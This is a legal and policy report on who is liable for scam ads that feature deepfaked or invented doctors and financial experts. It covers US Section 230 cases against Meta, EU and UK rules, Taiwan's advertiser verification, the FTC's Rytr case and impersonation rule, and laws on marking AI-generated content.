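Seeborg also found that a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud, because the ads had passed through its review system and were "facially ridiculous". Meta replied that software had done the reviewing. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance on that basis. Tushnet, a law professor, objects that this penalises a platform for using automated review instead of doing no review. The objection has some force, although platforms that earn money from ads have reasons to review them whatever the courts decide.

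Seeborg still dismissed the plaintiffs' case in June, under a 1998 law that bars most large state-law class actions over false statements in share sales. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that, to escape Section 230, the plaintiffs had to say that Meta made the false statements, which turned their case into a securities case. In July, another judge barred two similar suits for the same reason.

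That trap wouldn't affect a supplement buyer, because a capsule isn't a security. The buyer could use Seeborg's reasoning on Section 230, though other judges don't have to follow it. She would have two other problems. First, if the affiliate uploaded a finished video from an outside avatar tool, Meta may have added nothing false to it. (A platform that supplies the avatar itself is in a position closer to that of other toolmakers.) Second, a synthetic doctor recommending a blood-sugar supplement is more plausible than a Wall Street strategist offering 30% a day on WhatsApp, which makes it harder to show that the platform knew the ad was deceptive.

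Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day. The plaintiffs, financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used, complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg held that spreading content is different from creating it. In August 2026 Meta again relied on Section 230 to try to end the suit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*), and the judge called its arguments "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

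### Did Meta promise to remove scams?

Christopher Calise lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine kit advertised on Facebook. His 2021 class action relies on Meta's terms of service, which said that Meta would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful content, and on its community standards, which said that it removed content that defrauds people.

In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims such as negligence, but it sent the contract claims back to be reconsidered, because a company that makes a promise takes on a duty separate from its role as a publisher. In September 2025, Judge Jeffrey White held that Meta's two statements could be enforceable promises. He also refused to apply Meta's disclaimer of responsibility for other people's content, calling it "unconscionable".

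Meta has appealed, arguing that the community standards bind users and that the terms only express an aspiration, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Consumer groups responded in August 2026 with *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (Jain and Wiley, 2026), which argues that a reasonable reader would take the terms as a promise because Meta wrote "will", gave examples of what it would do, and told users about its dedicated teams. Seeborg had read similar terms the other way in *Bouck*, so the Ninth Circuit will in effect be choosing between the readings of two judges from the same district court.

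Goldman, also a law professor, strongly criticizes White's decision. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, he warns that Section 230 "may never recover" from this line of cases. The contract theory would cover health ads as easily as investment ads, but it depends on the wording of Meta's terms, which Meta could rewrite for the future if it loses.

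Meta treats its terms as binding on users. The Consumer Federation of America sued it in Washington, DC, in April 2026, and Winters, writing for the federation, says Meta wants the case dismissed partly because account holders agreed to those terms. Public authorities never agreed to them. Santa Clara County sued Meta in May under California's laws on false advertising and unfair business practices, seeking repayment, damages and an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The county still has to overcome Section 230, which also applies to state-law claims by governments.

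### The EU: liable after notice

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 also gives platforms conditional protection from liability. Under Article 6, a platform is not liable for content it stores for a user if it doesn't know the content is illegal and removes it quickly once it finds out. A victim seeking damages can also rely on facts that should have made the illegality apparent to the platform. The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor content.

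Anyone can give a platform the necessary knowledge by sending a notice precise enough for a careful platform to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about the endocrinologist can meet this standard because her line "I recommend this to my patients" is enough to break the EU's food rule against citing individual doctors.

A victim shouldn't have to report every copy. A German doctor well known from television reported one of the deepfake ads that used his likeness to sell weight-loss products. In March 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that once he had reported it, Meta had to find and block nearly identical videos without waiting for another notice. Sellers can avoid the block by changing the script or the doctor, but not by uploading the same video with a new caption.

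The exemption may not fit advertising well. It is meant for neutral services, and in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses it by playing an active role, for instance by optimising the presentation of offers or promoting them. Meta's systems choose who sees an ad and adjust its format, which looks like an active role. But the case concerned online auctions, and it is not settled how far the court's reasoning extends to automated ad delivery.

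The DSA also requires platforms to tell viewers who paid for an ad and to suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content. The largest platforms must keep public archives of ads and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. These duties cover both health and financial ads, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Platforms seem to do worst at suspending users. EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation, says in its summary of Reset Tech's work on fake health ads that Meta and Google removed ads but often left the accounts behind them active.

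In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over deceptive advertising. In December 2025 a spokesman told Reuters that the Commission had formally asked Meta how it handles scam ads, adding, "There are doubts about compliance."

### The ad with no address

In early May 2026 a member of the public told Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in Auckland, about a Facebook video in which she appeared to sell a miracle cure for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. The fake was styled as a news interview and also copied the journalist Mike McRoberts, according to NBR, the business news outlet where he works. The fake Perumal called the medical industry "a cartel". *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* (Jones, 2026) reports that Perumal suspects the makers used the 117 educational videos on her clinic's YouTube channel.

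Perumal went to the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies, and tried to report the ad to Meta, but she could not get it taken down. The video ran as a "dark ad", which appears in the feeds of people the advertiser selects and not on any public page. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a blog post that discusses her case, says that Meta's form called for the address of a post, which the ad didn't have. Perumal wrote about the experience in *New Zealand Doctor* ("Medical deepfakes target the vulnerable and degrade trust", 29 July). She told Jones that Meta's automated tools are built for ordinary copyright complaints, and she wants a separate route for medical professionals.

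Meta's public ad archive gives every ad an identification number, which the form could have asked for instead. The missing field matters because a legal system that makes platforms liable only for what they know depends on people being able to tell them. The DSA requires a notice to give the content's exact location, such as its web address, but it also requires platforms to make reporting easy. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram's reporting systems were too cumbersome. The DSA is EU law, so it does not help a surgeon in New Zealand.

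Some patients tried to buy the product, but their banks flagged the payments as fraudulent and blocked them. The sellers then pressed the patients to send their card details before a deadline. The banks stopped sales that Perumal could not stop by complaining to Meta, and they did so without having met her or knowing anything about eye medicine.

People who do manage to report an ad often see little result. Users who reported hundreds of ads with a fake endorsement by the Australian science broadcaster Karl Kruszelnicki were told that the ads broke no rules. Meta removed them after journalists called, but new versions appeared within days, according to ABC's *Scammers are using a fake, AI-generated Dr Karl to sell health pills* (2024). The New Zealand writer Dylan Reeve reported hundreds of scam ads and usually received an automated reply about six and a half days later, The Spinoff reports.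 *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) found that in September 2026 Canada still had no clear way to get deepfake doctors taken down.

### Russmedia: checking before publication

An EU judgment of 2 December 2025 makes some platforms responsible for ads before anyone complains. An unknown person had posted an ad on a Romanian classifieds site owned by Russmedia that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

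The Court of Justice held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, Russmedia shared responsibility with the advertiser for the personal data in the ad. Such a marketplace must identify ads containing sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life, before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse the ad. Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

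A doctor's face, name and voice are personal data, but a fake video in which she recommends a capsule usually reveals nothing sensitive about her, so the duty to check in advance probably doesn't apply. It might apply if the fake doctor said the capsule had cured her own diabetes, because the court treated the contents of the Romanian ad as sensitive even though they were false. Even without sensitive data, the ruling helps the real doctor argue that the platform shares responsibility for using her image unlawfully and can't rely on the hosting exemption.

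The court's reasoning seems to apply to Meta even though it is not a classifieds site, because the court relied on Russmedia's commercial use of the ads and its influence over how they appeared, and Meta does more of both. But national courts still have to apply the ruling to social networks. The ruling also doesn't cover invented doctors such as Elizabeth Hartman, who have no personal data unless the advertiser used a real person's face or name.

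### Financial ads get their own rules

A pending reform of EU payment law would place the clearest duties yet on platforms, almost all of them about money. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The member states' Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Ecovis expects the reform to apply about 21 months after publication, which would mean autumn 2028 (*RegRally Insights*, 2026).

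Under the new Payment Services Regulation, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate payment firms that had refunded the victims, according to the law firm Linklaters. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this rule as building on the DSA. The regulation would also let major platforms and search engines carry financial services ads only from companies authorised in the country concerned, according to the financial news site Finextra. That would stop the fund manager's ad, because its seller has no licence.

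Under the first rule, the platform owes nothing until a bank has refunded a customer. Banks must refund customers whom fraudsters tricked by posing as the bank, and customers who lost money because the bank's own fraud checks were inadequate. Someone who saw the fund manager in the ad and willingly transferred his savings to the trading app may not qualify for either kind of refund. A buyer of the blood-sugar capsule is even less likely to qualify, and the authorisation rule doesn't cover supplements.

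The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers more kinds of product. It will require the largest social networks and search engines to have proportionate systems to prevent users from seeing fraudulent paid ads, and to remove such ads quickly once they learn of them. An ad counts as fraudulent if it amounts to one of the listed offences, which include illegal financial promotions under section 21 but also ordinary fraud by false representation. A seller who dishonestly invents a doctor to sell capsules could therefore be covered, but an ad that merely breaks the food rule against citing doctors would not be.

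These duties are not yet in force. Ofcom, the regulator, must first publish a register of the services they apply to. It postponed the register from 2025 after a legal challenge from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and its revised plan was to publish in July 2026. A code of practice also still needs consultation and Parliament's approval, so enforcement before 2027 is unlikely. Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

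Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Once the government designates their industries, banks, phone companies and digital platforms will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties above A$50 million for the worst failures. Detailed codes will follow. The definition of a scam extends beyond finance, but a regulator might treat the sale of a real but useless supplement as an ordinary consumer complaint. The Australian Medical Association has since asked the government for clear, enforceable rules on online health advertising, which suggests that it doesn't expect the framework to be enough.

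| Rule | Investment ads | Health ads | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, after notice | Yes, after notice | In force |
| *Russmedia* ruling | Only if the ad uses a real person's data | Only if the ad uses a real person's data | Binding on EU courts |
| EU payment reform | Yes, including a ban on unauthorised advertisers | No ban, and compensation only in rare cases | Final vote due 14 December |
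| UK Online Safety Act ad duties | Yes | Only if the ad amounts to fraud | Not in force |
| Australian scams framework | Yes | Only if the ad counts as a scam | Being phased in |
| Taiwan's advertiser checks | Yes | Yes, because they cover all advertisers | In force |

### Does checking advertisers reduce scam ads?

The best test of requiring platforms to verify advertisers is Taiwan, which imposed the duty for financial products in 2023 and extended it to all advertisers in 2024. Reuters, drawing on internal Meta documents, reported that officials threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied.

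Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94% over about a year. Meta found in its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The ministry's 96% also reflects its other measures, which include scanning ads with its own AI system, running a portal where citizens report fraud, and fining platforms (Meta paid about $590,000 for four violations in 2025). The ministry also has an interest in a good result. Meta's 29% is closer to the effect of verification alone, measured soon after it began.

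Before the rules, Meta estimated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its policies on false advertising or banned products. As a rough guide, a 29% cut in all of it would have left about one ad in eight breaking those policies. Both figures combine health ads with other scams.

When Meta's system blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, it showed the same ads more often to users in other countries, and staff noted that the harm moved there along with the revenue. A Reuters reporter who tried to buy scam ads found that the system wouldn't let him target Taiwan or Singapore but let him choose the US, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil (Reuters, reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2025). One country's rule therefore protects its own users partly by shifting harm to users elsewhere, which is a good reason for large markets to adopt it together.

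In September 2025, Singapore also ordered Meta to act against fake ads and accounts that impersonated government officials, under threat of a fine. It later said that it would extend measures such as facial recognition to protect public figures. Because facial recognition looks for copies of faces on file, it cannot detect an invented doctor.

Identity checks also vary in quality. *Advertiser Verification Across Platforms* (2026), by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads Institute, found no common standard, and only TikTok, Google and Microsoft asked for proof of identity. X verified the institute's account within a second after the institute bought a premium subscription for about $10 a month. Maldita.es' *Verified scams* (2026) found that 170 Facebook and Instagram profiles with Meta's blue check ran 67,000 fraudulent investment ads in the first quarter of 2026. Some were stolen accounts,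 and others impersonated athletes, politicians or actors. Checking the account holder's identity does little to prevent fraud if a scammer can then take over the account.

For financial ads, Google checks whether a national regulator has authorised the advertiser, as well as checking the advertiser's identity. It extended the authorisation check to 24 more European countries on 23 July 2026 and says the system has blocked or removed 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide, as Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported. That figure doesn't show how many unauthorised ads got through. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* adds that the company's ordinary identity check covers more than 98% of the ads people see.

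Most supplement sellers have no licence for a platform to check, and an identity check would not have stopped Kilo, a registered Lithuanian company that could presumably have provided its registration documents. Asking for details about the endorser, such as a doctor's registration number, would catch its ads, but no law described here requires platforms to do so.

### What the ads were worth to Meta

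Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. The report, reprinted in Gulf Times as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, also cited an internal estimate of 15 billion scam ads a day across Meta's platforms. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher, and it charged suspected scammers below that level more for their ads. The higher price was meant to discourage them, but Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad that still ran.

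Meta called the estimates "rough and overly inclusive". The $16 billion was a projection that also covered things other than scams, such as illegal gambling, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of fraud. A narrower internal figure put revenue from scam ads that Meta considered "high risk" at up to $7 billion a year. Neither figure is specific to synthetic experts. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, according to the Ars Technica article *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*. Scams may have declined, but people like Reeve may also have stopped reporting them.

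According to the later Reuters documents, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $8 billion at 2024 levels. It could have introduced the checks in any country in less than six weeks, but it decided to verify everyone only where a law required it. Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures, and that advertisers whom Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue. The results in Taiwan partly support him, since most scam ads were still running after the 29% fall.

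According to one of those documents, when Japanese officials were searching Meta's ad archive to judge how well it controlled scams, staff ran the same searches, deleted the suspicious ads they found, and aimed to make such ads "not findable" for regulators and journalists. They later made the tactic part of a global playbook. Stone said this was not misleading because the ads also disappeared from the platforms. But an archive that Meta cleans by popular search terms will look cleaner than the feed, so researchers who use it to count fake doctors will probably count too few.

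## Are the makers of AI models and avatar tools responsible?

Toolmakers are rarely liable for a synthetic expert that a customer puts in an ad. US regulators can pursue a supplier that knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people. In 2024 the FTC tried to go further in a case against Rytr, an AI writing tool, but it abandoned that position in December 2025. The newer laws in the EU, California and China mostly require toolmakers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content. Those marks can help investigators identify the tool that produced a fake doctor, but outside China toolmakers generally have no duty to refuse to make one.

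### What each company can see

The endocrinologist in the first test ad could have come from a general model provider, from an avatar tool or from the platform that ran the ad.

A model provider may know little about how an image will be used. Someone can ask an image model for a woman of about 50 in a white coat without mentioning a supplement. If the request comes through an avatar tool that has licensed the model, the provider may not know who the customer is. If the provider has published the model for anyone to download, the affiliate can run it on a laptop without the provider seeing the request.

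The company behind an avatar tool sees more than the maker of an AI model, because it receives the script and the choice of face. It has the line "I recommend this to my patients", perhaps a picture of the bottle, and every other video the account has made. It doesn't see the published ad, so it can't tell whether the customer added a notice or published the video at all. It can at least ask for consent when an avatar depicts a real person. Synthesia and HeyGen, two of the best-known avatar companies, require the person to record a statement before they build a custom avatar, but that check doesn't cover invented doctors.

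A platform that offers its own avatars has nearly all the information about how advertisers use them. TikTok, for example, supplies the Symphony avatars and also runs the ads, so it has the script, the finished ad, the advertiser's account, the page the ad links to and any complaints from viewers. It would struggle to argue, as a model provider can, that it did not know how the customer planned to use a synthetic doctor.

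### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold subscriptions to more than 40 AI writing tools for text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", generated product reviews from a product title or a few keywords. For $29 a month, a user could generate unlimited reviews.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to the complaint, the reviews the tool generated contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if published. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. The FTC charged Rytr with unfairness and with providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that makes a supplier liable for giving others the tools to deceive.

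The theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. A clothing company falsely labelled its garments as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought the garments knew the labels were false. The Court held that the company had given the shops the means to defraud their own customers.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the Rytr case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the complaint did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had published. He also thought the tool had an obvious honest use in helping customers draft reviews of things they had bought. He argued that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too, as would Adobe whenever someone used Photoshop to fake a celebrity endorsement.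 He compared Rytr's tool to Sony's Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for buyers who copied television programmes, because the recorder also had substantial lawful uses.

The pencil comparison is weak in one respect. According to the FTC, Rytr's tool invented experiences that the user had never mentioned, which a pencil can't do. Ferguson answered that an honest user would correct the draft before posting it. His point about the missing evidence is harder to rebut, because the FTC could have looked for published reviews and apparently either didn't or found none.

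Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to the use of a settlement in the Rytr case. She argued that other companies study settlements and change their behaviour, even when a court would have been very unlikely to accept the legal theory. Because Rytr settled, no court considered the theory in its case. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, thought the case was new mainly because it held a company directly liable for what third parties might do with its product, and less because it involved AI.

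The final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

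### When a supplier can still be liable

Means-and-instrumentalities liability survived the reversal. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes at least three situations in which it can apply and says the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them. An avatar company could fit any of them, depending on how it runs its business.

A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material. The FTC said Rytr had not done this, because the complaint alleged only that customers might have used the tool to create such material. An avatar company that offered a ready-made template of a "cardiologist" praising a capsule would be at greater risk of liability. So might a company whose software turns the request "blood sugar capsule, trustworthy doctor" into a script about 20 years of clinical practice. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg held that Meta had created the wording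 its AI added to scam ads. The ruling concerned Section 230, a different law, but his view of who writes AI-generated text is hard to reconcile with the FTC's.

A supplier can also be liable if its product is inherently deceptive. The FTC spent decades pursuing companies that made punch boards for shops to use in illegal lotteries. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the Rytr case if the tool had had no legitimate use. A stock avatar in a white coat has many legitimate uses, including training films, drama and hospital information videos, while a pack of avatars marketed as "doctors who sell supplements" would have far fewer.

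The other basis for holding a supplier liable is its knowledge of the deception. In *Waltham Watch* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a business that used it to pass off other companies' clocks as the clockmaker's own. The clockmaker knew and did nothing, and a federal appeals court held it liable. Under the FTC's order, a supplier can be liable if it only had "reason to know". Ferguson was less consistent in his dissent. He used the same phrase but concluded that the government must show that the defendant knew.

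The FTC did not think that thousands of reviews from one account gave Rytr reason to know of any deception, because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew the reviews were published or used to deceive. An avatar company's records can be stronger evidence. An AI-drafted review of a kettle may be true, but a stock avatar has no patients, so the line "I recommend this to my patients" is false as soon as a seller uses it in an ad. The company would still have to know, or have reason to know, that the video was an ad and not a sketch or a training exercise. That would be hard to deny if the same account had made 200 videos of doctors holding bottles from different brands.

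A complaint is the clearest way to give a company knowledge of misuse. If a surgeon whose likeness had been copied told an avatar company which account had made the fake, and the company kept serving that account, its position would look much like the clockmaker's. But the surgeon would first have to find out which tool had made the video.

In *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, Hogan Lovells interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a tool unfair. The FTC's interpretation could change again under other commissioners, and state attorneys general can still apply their own laws.

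### The impersonation rule

The FTC also tried to write supplier liability into a rule, but dropped the attempt before the change of administration. Its Impersonation Rule, issued on 1 March 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or a business and falsely claiming a connection with one. An invented cardiologist "from the Mayo Clinic" would therefore break the rule, but one with no named employer probably wouldn't.

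The first version of the FTC's impersonation rule, from 2022, would have made suppliers liable for impersonation whether or not they knew about it. Commenters objected that this would punish companies that didn't know what their customers were doing, and the agency removed the provision. On the day it published the final rule, the FTC proposed two additions in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). One would ban the impersonation of individuals, and the other would make suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation.

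The ban on impersonating individuals would have mattered a great deal for synthetic experts because the proposed definition included fictitious people, so an advertiser could have broken it by posing as Elizabeth Hartman. Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit that took part in the process (*FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*), also raised the subject of virtual influencers who "impersonate" people.

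Most of the argument was about suppliers. The Consumer Federation of America (2024), commenting with other consumer and privacy groups, suggested the FTC might presume companies offering generative AI were on notice of fraud, because their products were so risky. EPIC, a privacy organisation that joined the comment, argued that suppliers often act as gatekeepers, so scams on the current scale would be nearly impossible without them. Szóka and Jung (2024), of the think tank TechFreedom, replied that the rule would cut short the debate about whether Section 230 protects AI tools. Trade associations predicted it would discourage useful products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban on impersonating individuals but opposed the "reason to know" standard for suppliers.

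The consumer groups' presumption goes too far. If every company that offers a video generator is on notice from the day it opens, "reason to know" no longer distinguishes careless companies from careful ones. But the trade associations' objection applies mainly to that presumption, much less to a duty to act on a specific complaint.

In December 2024 the FTC announced that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024), ten days after the same leadership had finalised the Rytr order. The agency held a hearing in January 2025 on the other proposal, a ban on impersonating individuals, but the ban does not seem to have been finalised. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 still lists the Impersonation Rule among its current rulemakings.

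On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in impersonation scams. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the announcement concerns how platforms optimise advertising and gives no details of any change. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) reports the agency's complaint that platforms have amplified these scams and make money from optimising ads whether or not the advertiser is legitimate. Unless the FTC also finishes the ban on impersonating individuals, a stricter rule for platforms would still miss most invented doctors.

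### Hidden marks

Toolmakers have a duty to mark what their tools produce. These marks are for software to read, unlike the labels that advertisers must show to viewers.

| Law | Who must add the mark | What the mark must convey | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text | That AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
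| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users | The provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Services that generate content for the public | That the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number | 1 September 2025 |

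The EU's later date comes from a deal that Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026. The duty has exceptions, such as software that only helps with standard editing, and it applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. It has no minimum number of users, so small avatar companies must comply too.

California's law does not cover small companies. But a large provider that licenses its system to a smaller avatar company must require that company by contract to keep the system's ability to add the mark. Providers must also offer the public a free tool that detects content made by their own systems. According to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from 2028 makers of new cameras and other recording devices must embed similar marks in genuine footage by default.

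China requires a visible label as well as the hidden one. A service may omit the visible label at a user's request, but only after getting the user to accept responsibility for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months. Platforms must check for the hidden label and show viewers a notice when they find it. The measures also prohibit anyone from maliciously removing or forging a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

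An investigator could use an intact mark of the Californian kind to find out which company's system made the synthetic endocrinologist, and when. The company could then look up the identifier in its records and find the customer's account, and possibly a payment card. The date would also show whether the video was made before 2 August 2026, which would exempt it from the EU's rule on visible labels. The mark doesn't have to name the customer, however, so identifying them depends on the company keeping records and answering the investigator's letter.

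Like a visible "AI-generated" label, a mark can show how a video was made but not whether its content is true. The absence of a mark proves even less, because the video may have been filmed with a camera, the model may not add marks, or someone may have removed the mark.

The marks that identify AI-generated content are often easy to remove, and are sometimes removed by accident. Many are metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. A screen recording doesn't copy it, and many platforms strip it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with this kind of mark to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and only in the description. From January 2027, California will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping such data.

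Other marks, such as Google's SynthID, are watermarks in the pixels or the sound. They survive compression and cropping much better, but researchers have removed some of them by running an image through a second AI model. People who download an open model can often delete the code that adds the watermark. And because each company's detector mainly recognises its own marks, someone who doesn't know which company's tool made a fake doctor may have to try several detectors.

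Marks still catch careless operators, such as those whose Facebook posts Maldita.es recognised as AI-made by their visible watermarks.

### What the tools' own policies say

Most large AI companies already prohibit the two test ads, though seldom explicitly. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI comes closest to an explicit ban. It prohibits "misleading claims of expertise or capability in sensitive areas" that are meant to deceive, and gives health and finance as examples, which covers both the endocrinologist and the "former fund manager".

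OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit scams, impersonation, and tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The endocrinologist's advice isn't tailored to anybody, so the general ban on scams fits her case better than the one on medical advice. Synthesia, which mostly serves companies making training videos, has barred customers from using its stock avatars in paid social media ads. This rule is much simpler because it doesn't depend on the script or anyone's intentions, but Synthesia can't easily see where a video ends up. Competitors such as Arcads and Creatify could hardly adopt it, since they sell AI actors specifically for advertising.

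No published test seems to have checked whether a range of avatar tools will create a fictional doctor to sell a supplement. The closest is a test of voice cloning, which can be used to imitate real experts. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical safeguard against cloning a person's voice without permission. Some only asked users to tick a box confirming they had the right to do so.

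There is also indirect evidence that AI tools let users create invented experts. The Guardian journalist who built a supplement shop and 12 AI personas in one working day evidently met few refusals, as did the creators of the hundreds of Rosabella videos.

### Should the tools refuse?

In its October 2026 commentary, the *People's Daily* puts the generating tools first among the reasons AI doctors keep appearing. A user can upload a photo, type a sentence and within minutes have a "medical worker" promoting a medicine. The newspaper complains that many apps advertise one-click generation but set no limits on requests for doctors who sell products. It says generating software cannot "only generate and not review" and wants the tools to restrict such requests.

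The demand has a basis in Chinese law. Since 2023 the country's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, have required services to verify users' identities and screen what users enter and what the service produces. The demand is therefore for stricter enforcement as much as for a new duty. No Western law on AI-generated media requires such general screening.

The usual defense of toolmakers is the one Ferguson made about Rytr, that honest and dishonest customers ask for the same thing. A hospital wants a doctor in a white coat to explain insulin, a television writer wants a quack for a comedy, and a charity wants an example of a scam for a leaflet. Each of these requests can look the same as a dishonest seller's. A tool that refused them all would be useless to hospitals, and one that tried to infer users' motives would often be wrong.

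The reply is convincing when an avatar doctor explains a disease, but weaker when a stock avatar recommends a named product to "her patients", because no real doctor could be behind that claim. The remaining honest uses are mostly fiction, satire and teaching, and a large caption saying the doctor doesn't exist would do them little harm. An avatar tool could add this caption automatically whenever a script has an invented doctor endorse a product, without judging the customer's intentions. If a customer wants a licensed avatar of a real doctor, the tool could ask for the doctor's registration number and consent.

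Sellers could get around such a check by cropping out the caption or running an open model, which nobody supervises. They could also use one service to generate a silent woman in a white coat and another to generate a voice reading about blood sugar, then join the two in an ordinary video editor. Neither service would receive a request for a doctor selling anything. These methods take more skill or time than one-click generation, so refusals and captions would probably discourage an affiliate working alone much more than a business like Kilo, which could afford to hire an editor.

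## Why do so many of these ads go unpunished?

Most ads with synthetic experts go unpunished because the authorities either can't find the people who made them or catch so few that making the ads is worth the risk. A real doctor whose face appears in a fake can sue, but the case will often cost more than the doctor recovers. If the doctor is invented, nobody can bring that kind of case.

### What can a copied doctor sue for?

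English law gives people no general right to control the use of their own image, so a doctor whose likeness is copied in an ad has to rely on claims developed for other purposes. The closest fit is probably passing off, which protects a trader's reputation against false suggestions that the trader supplies or endorses something. The doctor has to prove goodwill (a reputation that brings in customers), a misrepresentation, and damage to that goodwill.

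*Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (Bosher, 2026) describes two celebrities who won lawsuits over the use of their images. Rihanna won against Topshop, which had sold T-shirts with her picture on them, because buyers could take them for official merchandise. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won against Talk Radio, which had altered a photograph of him on the phone so that he appeared to be holding a branded radio. A deepfake of a surgeon holding a bottle of capsules misleads viewers in much the same way as the Irvine photograph.

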